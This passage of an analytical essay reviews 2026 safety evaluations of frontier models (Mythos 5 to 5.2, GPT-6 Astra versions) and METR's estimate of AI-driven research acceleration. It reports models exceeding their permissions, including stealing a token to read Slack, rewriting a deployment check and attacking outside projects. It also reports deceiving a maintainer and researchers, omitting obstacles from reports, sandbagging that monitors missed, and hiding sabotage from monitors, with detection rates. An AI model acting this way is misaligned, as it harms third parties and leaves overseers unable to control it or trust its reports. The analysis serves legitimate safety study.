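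The other incident is harder to blame on a faulty setup. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

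Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models. The first is motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion, and the second is a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards.

As far as these accounts show, Mythos 5 deceived an outsider to finish its assignment, which is not scheming. But the incident weakens the claim that known misalignment does little harm, because faults Anthropic already knew about led a model to attack a stranger's project.

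Anthropic published the August report before reviewing the transcripts of the UK AISI incident, so the move to "low" reflected a loss of confidence rather than a new calculation. Mowshowitz thinks the arguments never supported "very low", and notes that Anthropic's eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so his point holds unless Anthropic's overall rating excludes deliberately engineered misalignment. He leans towards "medium", but Anthropic doesn't define these words strictly, so the reasons it gives are more informative than the label.

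### How often Mythos 5.1 went unnoticed

The September release tested the claim about covert capability. On LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. The table shows how often each model went unnoticed by its monitor. Mythos Preview faced the monitor Anthropic was using in April, and Mythos 5.1 faced its stronger replacement.

| | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
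|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, older monitor | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1, newer monitor | 22% | 13.9% |

Anthropic gave this comparison as a reason not to raise the risk above "low". Both the model and the monitor had improved, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was not much better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when first deployed. Anthropic added that Mythos 5.1 did no better than Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, another concealment test, and was only slightly better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

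The argument works for the setting with extended reasoning, where the rate fell slightly, but in the other setting the rate rose by nearly half despite the stronger monitor. If each attempt had a separate 22% chance of going unnoticed, a model that needed three successes in a row would manage it about 1% of the time, so a long campaign of sabotage would probably fail. But a single damaging act would go unnoticed about one time in five, and a model that had found a reliable blind spot could use it repeatedly. The comparison also assumes that April's level of risk was acceptable, and its conclusion will hold only while Anthropic's monitors improve as fast as its models.

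These rates count against the strong form of the window claim. METR and Anthropic both estimate that Mythos 5.1 speeds up research, and the model can sometimes hide forbidden work from a capable monitor when told to. Whether the weak form holds depends on the model's inclinations and on the other safeguards.

The evidence about Mythos 5.1's inclinations was mixed. In simulated conversations, it misbehaved less than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5. Under pressure, it was less honest than other recent Claude models and more often agreed to say things it knew were false if it thought they would do little harm. During outside testing, it used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

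In Anthropic's own use, the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally overstated what the user had allowed. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-running deception, but it used the same kind of monitor that had missed 22% of the hidden work in the harder setting.

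## OpenAI's GPT-6 models: a release stopped by alignment tests

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a version of its strongest model, after judging it to be below High in AI Self-improvement. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in two of OpenAI's tests. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach High.

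### Why OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra below High

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same five self-improvement tests as the GPT-5.6 card. The clearest result is on the research debugging test, where Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the test's 41 real bugs. GPT-5.5 had scored about 50% in April. Astra was also strong at writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at making a small language model train faster.

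This time OpenAI wrote that the debugging test has a warning score for High and that Astra was below it, but did not publish the warning score. If each bug counts equally, that score is at least 33 out of 41, so Astra was one to nine bugs short. In a later appendix, OpenAI described the same result as below "Critical" instead of High. That was probably a slip, but outsiders can't check without the warning score.

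OpenAI noted that Astra solved only some of the bugs that take experienced researchers hours or days. A good mid-career engineer would presumably miss some of them too, so this is weak evidence that Astra was less helpful than such an engineer. A better argument for the ruling is that debugging is only one part of research. OpenAI had outside groups test Astra's biological and cyber abilities, its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, but it listed no outside group testing for self-improvement. METR had done that testing for GPT-5.6 two months earlier.

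OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September and judged both to be below High. That judgment is easier to accept because both models scored slightly lower than their predecessors on the debugging test.

### Better behaviour in the tests

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached Critical in cybersecurity, so its conduct mattered more. OpenAI had also just dealt with the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models misbehaved severely while working on very hard hacking exercises. It now required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely, and monitored all their work with tools.

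The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed most of the test situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are far higher than in normal use. The last row instead comes from replays of 54,218 real tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its coding tool.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
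| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assignment | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in realistic office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for AI agents | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Did something a user would strongly object to, in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

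OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model to pass them. It based the planted-target test on the Hugging Face incident. In this test, the model gets an extremely hard hacking exercise. It could also get the answer from an easier target in the surrounding test software, but it has no permission to attack that target.

Astra still sometimes went further than its users had allowed. In one replayed task, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it rewrote a script that blocked unreviewed code from going live. It also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

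UK AISI found a similar weakness in simulated hacking exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects or took similar malicious steps in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra was therefore much better at respecting a stated limit than at inferring one. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

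Apollo was more doubtful, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. It had only three days to test the model, and references to being tested appeared in 41.1% of its runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

The replays are more reassuring, although Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, unless Astra often recognised the replays without writing that it had.

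### Harder to monitor

OpenAI could learn less from Astra's reasoning about what the model was doing. When its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever (1.7%). When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the right answer.

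Astra also needed written reasoning less. UK AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 31-minute estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

These abilities make sandbagging harder to detect, which affects the ruling on research ability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on two tests and hide that it was doing so. On a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On Monorepo-Bench, the coding test that OpenAI had used in its self-improvement rulings until the spring, the same kind of monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which also had access to the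 model's actions, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-6 Astra sandbagged on the research tests, and the model's scores on them rose. But a "below High" ruling depends on low scores reflecting the model's real ability. OpenAI had shown that its monitors would miss such deception, so it had to trust that Astra was not inclined to sandbag. Records of how much Astra helped researchers in their daily work would have been a useful check.

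Monitors did much better against sabotage. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding tasks along with secret ones, such as switching off monitoring or moving protected model weights. A specialised monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. In one attempt it missed, Astra, which had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage, sent a request to an unmonitored server while continuing genuine work, and described the change as a narrow test. Astra also sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitor from assigning the top priority, which alerts the security team.

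When the secret task was a mathematics problem that needed long written reasoning, the monitor always caught Astra. OpenAI inferred that Astra could mainly hide misbehaviour that it didn't have to think through in writing. This limits what Astra can hide, but the limit is weaker than it used to be if Astra can do mathematics in its head that would take a human half an hour.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considered the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned, but did not specify the limit.

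### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. The new model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays the Journal's report.

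OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

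OpenAI's account is milder than the Journal's, but the two are compatible. A model that does something it wasn't allowed to do and omits it from its report has exceeded its task and deceived its overseers, whatever its reason. Neither account shows that GPT-6.1 Astra had a hidden goal. The faults resemble those OpenAI had described in earlier models, which overreached to finish a task and then reported the work misleadingly.

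The decision did not depend on the model's research ability. OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra under the self-improvement thresholds alone, because even a High rating in that category requires only tighter security. OpenAI's framework has no level for dishonesty or for exceeding instructions.

The cybersecurity threshold may have mattered indirectly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had named two main ways a model at Critical could cause harm: a criminal could misuse it, or it could attack something without authorisation. OpenAI wrote that preventing the second "requires a high standard of model alignment". GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be more capable, so it was probably at Critical too. A poor result on scope is much more serious in a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself, and a tendency to exceed its authority would have undermined OpenAI's safety case.

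OpenAI continued the 6.1 series after the cancellation. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes results from several of the same alignment tests. OpenAI had also launched always-on agents called "dots" on 29 September, the day after it confirmed the cancellation. These ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, which also had trouble staying within scope when OpenAI tested the agents. Given a series of related tasks with changing permissions, it overstepped in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches. So the predecessor that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to match was not especially reliable on long series of tasks.

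### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after the cancellation. It judged that Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol did not, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. OpenAI called Astra the first model it was deploying externally at that level, which leaves open whether a model it kept for internal use had reached High earlier.

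OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and did not present this as a precaution. In biology, by contrast, it has treated models as High because of uncertainty, and in cybersecurity it first announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. Its published rulings on self-improvement went straight from "does not reach" for GPT-6 Astra to "meets" for GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks. A model that could fix 32 of 41 difficult research bugs was a natural candidate for the cautious treatment OpenAI uses in other areas.

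OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High self-improvement from those that are only informative. This is clearer than the earlier cards, which listed all the tests together. OpenAI also took more precautions than its framework specifically requires at High, including extra monitoring and alignment checks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for admitting that the model is High instead of avoiding the question. He thinks the added precautions have some value but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

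OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving long tasks with tools. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on scope and reporting, so GPT-6.2 seems to have reversed most of that decline. But both 6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, which is close to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release. OpenAI evidently considered the problem less serious this time, or thought its safeguards could deal with it.

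For a research assistant, this fault is a practical problem as well as a safety one. Suppose a model can't access a third of the data for an experiment, runs the experiment on the rest and reports only the result. The result may be wrong, and a researcher who doesn't know about the missing data has no reason to check.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a more test-aware model mean OpenAI's position is getting worse, because the tests have become less informative. He expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter, though he accepts that monitors which also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

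His first point is sound if GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI could check this by comparing the test results with how often its monitors flag the model in real use, and by setting aside the runs in which the model mentions being tested. His second point is a forecast, but GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend that had worried OpenAI in September. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens. If some of that reduction comes from shorter reasoning, monitors will have less to read, which was the main reason GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

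In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The cancellation delayed a better version of Astra by about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1. That is a real disadvantage in a market where companies release new models every few weeks. It is also a short time to correct a tendency to deceive, and OpenAI may have only produced a model that does better on the tests.

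### A more useful model that behaved worse

The cancellation gives some support to the weak form of the window claim, which says that either overseers would probably catch a model that misbehaved or the model isn't inclined to misbehave. GPT-6.1 Astra was more inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, and OpenAI noticed this before the public could use the model. OpenAI then cancelled the planned release of its most capable model, so it was willing to act on what it found.

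GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was that it needed less human help, but it was also less trustworthy. Its faults were the kind that make it risky to leave a model unsupervised, so it may not have been more useful for unsupervised work.

There is no sign that more capable models generally behave worse. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and did much better on nearly all the alignment tests. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse on two of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly returned to GPT-6 Astra's level. These changes happened within about four months, which shows that models' inclinations can shift quickly from one release to the next.

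The more serious limitation is that a model with the same faults might have passed if it had recognised the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra passed, but it showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI may have improved the model's behaviour, or the model may have behaved well because it recognised more of the tests. The first explanation is quite plausible, since OpenAI also monitors the model in use, but the published alignment scores aren't enough to distinguish the two.

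Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model for its own AI research. OpenAI addresses this by requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before wide internal use, which could prevent more harm than a decision about the public release. The window claim therefore depends mainly on what OpenAI allowed GPT-6.1 Astra to do internally before and after finding the problem.

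### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators need enough time and access to help answer questions like this. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing, and could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for comparison. UK AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors would catch Astra during longer tasks with tools. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in some long simulated exercises.

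In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements that should improve on this. The four assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research nonprofit) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

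These limits are reasonable for trade secrets and security flaws, but they could hide the details needed to check a ruling. OpenAI's warning score for High on the debugging test, for example, might count as confidential. Even a few weeks' delay could matter, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The agreed scopes matter just as much, because an assessor who studies only released models would not see a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, and one who studies only alignment could not say whether a model had reached High.

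## Claude Mythos 5.2: an outside check on the pace of research

In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had returned to their earlier rate of improvement after a single jump with Mythos Preview. But on 5 November METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Four days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and ruled that the model did not trigger the automated R&D threshold, which a company can meet by doubling its pace of progress.

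### The ruling

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk from automated research as low because the model performed well below the company's own researchers and engineers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a successor that is better at coding, reasoning and vision. Before release, the new model rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours in a form that a computer can check. It also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers finish software migrations that Anthropic says would otherwise have been infeasible.

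Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers the new model moderately more capable than the last. He describes Anthropic's rulings as judgment calls, in which the company collects a lot of data, sees the numbers go up and decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He agrees with the ruling on biological weapons and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but he rejects the ruling on AI research.

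Anthropic had been less definite in the filing for its planned sale of shares. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic wrote there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically faster progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. In November Anthropic also decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

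That decision is consistent with the ruling on Mythos 5.2 if one is about the company and the other about a single model. But the pace of progress is hard to attribute to a single model, since any help Mythos 5.2 gives will show up only in later models. A ruling on this part of the threshold therefore depends on how fast the whole company is progressing, which METR tried to measure.

### What METR could see

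Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power and staffing figures, and its own forecasts and analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. This was far more access than the ten days with one model that METR had for Mythos 5.1. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

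METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

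Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. That is believable, since competitors would want to know what speeds up AI research. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders will rarely be able to check a ruling on this threshold, because the best evidence of acceleration will usually be the most valuable to competitors.

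### About twice as fast

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear description and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the index alone can't rule out that progress hardly sped up, and METR's confidence in a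 figure near 2 is based partly on evidence that isn't public.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the real acceleration is smaller than it looks. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to put less weight on the 1.4.

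The unreleased models help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support Anthropic's September view that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. That seems a fair middle position, though dprkay chose the lines by eye from a graph with few points.

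| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, about late September, as cited by Mowshowitz | At least 1.5 |
| A later system card for a Haiku model, as cited by Mowshowitz | About 1.7 |
| METR, capability index, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, capability index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump followed by a steeper line | 1.63 |
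| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 not surprising) |

Few people had expected this. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The pace without AI

A measured doubling in the pace of research could have causes other than AI. Attributing it to AI requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help, while accounting for changes in its computing power, staff and training methods over the same period.

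METR confidently ruled out one explanation, that Anthropic had simply begun to increase its training compute faster. This fits with Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in ability and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outsiders had typically guessed higher, so they would have attributed to more compute some of the progress that came from better algorithms. But better algorithms can themselves come from more researchers or more computing power for experiments, as well as from AI.

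Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas.

Progress can also speed up because researchers find a more productive way to train models. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. These models arrived during METR's baseline period, so its average may mix a slower pace with a faster one. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

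METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026 it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it was very unsure of that figure. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. METR's central figures therefore support the claim that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but they imply that AI's own effect was somewhat less than a doubling.

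Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, compared with about 4 times for Mythos Preview in April. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that the staff's figure is consistent with the smaller gain in overall progress. In her simple model, doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much research labour at the start, and more later, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. She suggests that it now takes about 10 times as much.

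The poll also gives a rough check on Anthropic's April estimate, which implied an elasticity of about 0.19. At that elasticity, a 12-fold uplift would multiply progress by 1.6, close to the figure of about 1.7 from METR's central estimates. Both inputs are rough, so the agreement may be luck, but it suggests that Anthropic's low elasticity was reasonable and that the uplift grew faster than one might have expected in April.

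To avoid relying on staff opinions, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated research output from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa found that, under standard economic models, this implied more than twice the research output per person. In one simple model, if code makes up a third of the value of research and everything else stays the same, output doubles (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2). If code makes up half, output rises by a factor of about 2.8. But Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

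All of these signs arrive late. In October 2026 the index mostly reflected help from models that staff had been using for some time, and dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effect on progress. Outsiders see the result later still. Kaplan's post mentions an unreleased model that scores 186.3 on the index, while the best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 (Lifland, 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*). If the two scales match, that gap is nearly three months of progress at the pace dprkay reads from METR's graph, about 29 points a year.

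The post also gives figures for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training. Loss doesn't hit a ceiling the way a benchmark score does, but it doesn't measure what a model learns later, including much of the skill at long tasks that makes a model useful for research.

### Is the ruling credible?

Mowshowitz thinks the public is "being gaslit" about the ruling, since only days earlier METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and potentially 3. After reading METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra also concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

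Parts of the policy's wording clearly favour them. The policy requires it to be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's estimate of 80% easily satisfies that. It also requires further acceleration to look likely if the trend continues. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

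Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about how far the acceleration could go. He describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which produces more research, which in turn produces better models. The recent speed-up convinces him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. It also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain from extra labour. But that shortage could still limit progress later, so he doesn't think runaway progress is inevitable. Under the policy, though, it matters only whether more acceleration is likely, and Davidson's doubts are mainly about what happens after AI research is fully automated.

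The size of the speed-up is less clear. The policy requires twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. If other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, Anthropic would need to reach 2.4 times, which is more than METR's central estimate of 2. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. That is within the range METR would not find surprising, but well above its central estimate.

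The policy also requires twice the fastest earlier pace, while METR compared recent progress with an average. If Anthropic's fastest run of three generations was 20% above that average, a measured pace of 1.9 times the average would be about 1.6 times the fastest pace. So Anthropic could reasonably say in early November that it had not yet observed the doubling its policy describes.

The view that Anthropic did not expect a doubling is much harder to defend. Under the policy, an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold, AI's contribution was growing, and Anthropic had just told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Anthropic conceded most of this point in its November decision about the company's overall pace. The ruling on Mythos 5.2 may still have had a practical effect, because some of Anthropic's commitments depend on whether a particular model has crossed the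 threshold.

Anthropic's earlier disclosures also give Mowshowitz some reason for distrust. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the company might plausibly have exceeded 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was not false. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

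METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic may have declared the threshold met four months late, although on METR's own figures the declaration may equally have been on time.

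### Research judgment

Anthropic's models would also meet the threshold if they could replace its whole research staff, but METR's November findings did not suggest that they could. METR described AI mainly as helping people do research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. In September, the models had done best on tasks with a clear score, and their main weakness had been judgment in open-ended research.

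On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models could do tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this time horizon, about an hour in March 2025, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months means doubling every 4.2 months on average, so the recent pace looks somewhat faster, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

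These results mostly extend an existing strength. A model that can work for the equivalent of 27 hours towards a checkable answer may still choose a poor question or misjudge its own idea. The Fermat result is an extreme case of a checkable answer, since a computer can confirm every step of such a proof. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which is more direct evidence about judgment, but they warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

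*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested one part of judgment more directly, by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill could not explain a good result. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, so it needed about 43% as much for the same progress. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

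This is evidence against the idea that models have generally weak research judgment. It fits with METR's findings if models are now good at choosing the next experiment once they have a question and can see results, but are still worse at deciding which questions matter, judging arguments and reporting honestly what they found. Eight tasks are too few to show how far the skill extends. The best human attempt is a demanding comparison, but recruited experts don't know a laboratory's code and past failures as its own experts do.

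A model that learns as much from less than half the computing power partly removes the limit Anthropic had expected to hold progress back. If the gains in *TasteVal* carry over to Anthropic's own experiments, the same amount of AI help should speed up progress more than it did in April.

### Concealment

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the system card for Mythos 5.2 says the model was better at acting covertly than earlier Claude models on several tests, particularly when the monitor couldn't read its reasoning. In the passage TechCrunch quotes, Anthropic wrote that low absolute scores on its new tests support safety claims that rely on detecting harmful actions in high-stakes situations. That is a narrower claim than TechCrunch's reading, which was that the model can't act covertly against its user.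 A low score still means the model sometimes succeeded, and because the tests are new, it doesn't show how the model would have done on the tests Anthropic used before.

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also say more often than any of Anthropic's other recent models that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes it harder to know how they will behave in real use, and it expects the difficulty to grow. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5.1 at hiding forbidden work on several tests, and Anthropic has less reason to trust its good behaviour in them.

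For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had argued that better monitors made up for better concealment. At twice the old pace, concealment would improve as much in six months as it used to in a year, and Anthropic would have half as long to improve its monitors to match. The same models could help build those monitors, but Anthropic would then be relying on the models' honesty in work it finds hard to check.

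## Did useful research ability come before the ability to scheme?

If the window claim is right, models should have become very useful for research before they became able, or inclined, to scheme successfully. The table compares the main cases. Where a developer made no formal argument about scheming, the last column reflects the tests and safeguards it relied on.

| Model | Ruling on AI research | Best evidence of usefulness | Finding on scheming | Main ground for accepting the risk |
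|---|---|---|---|---|
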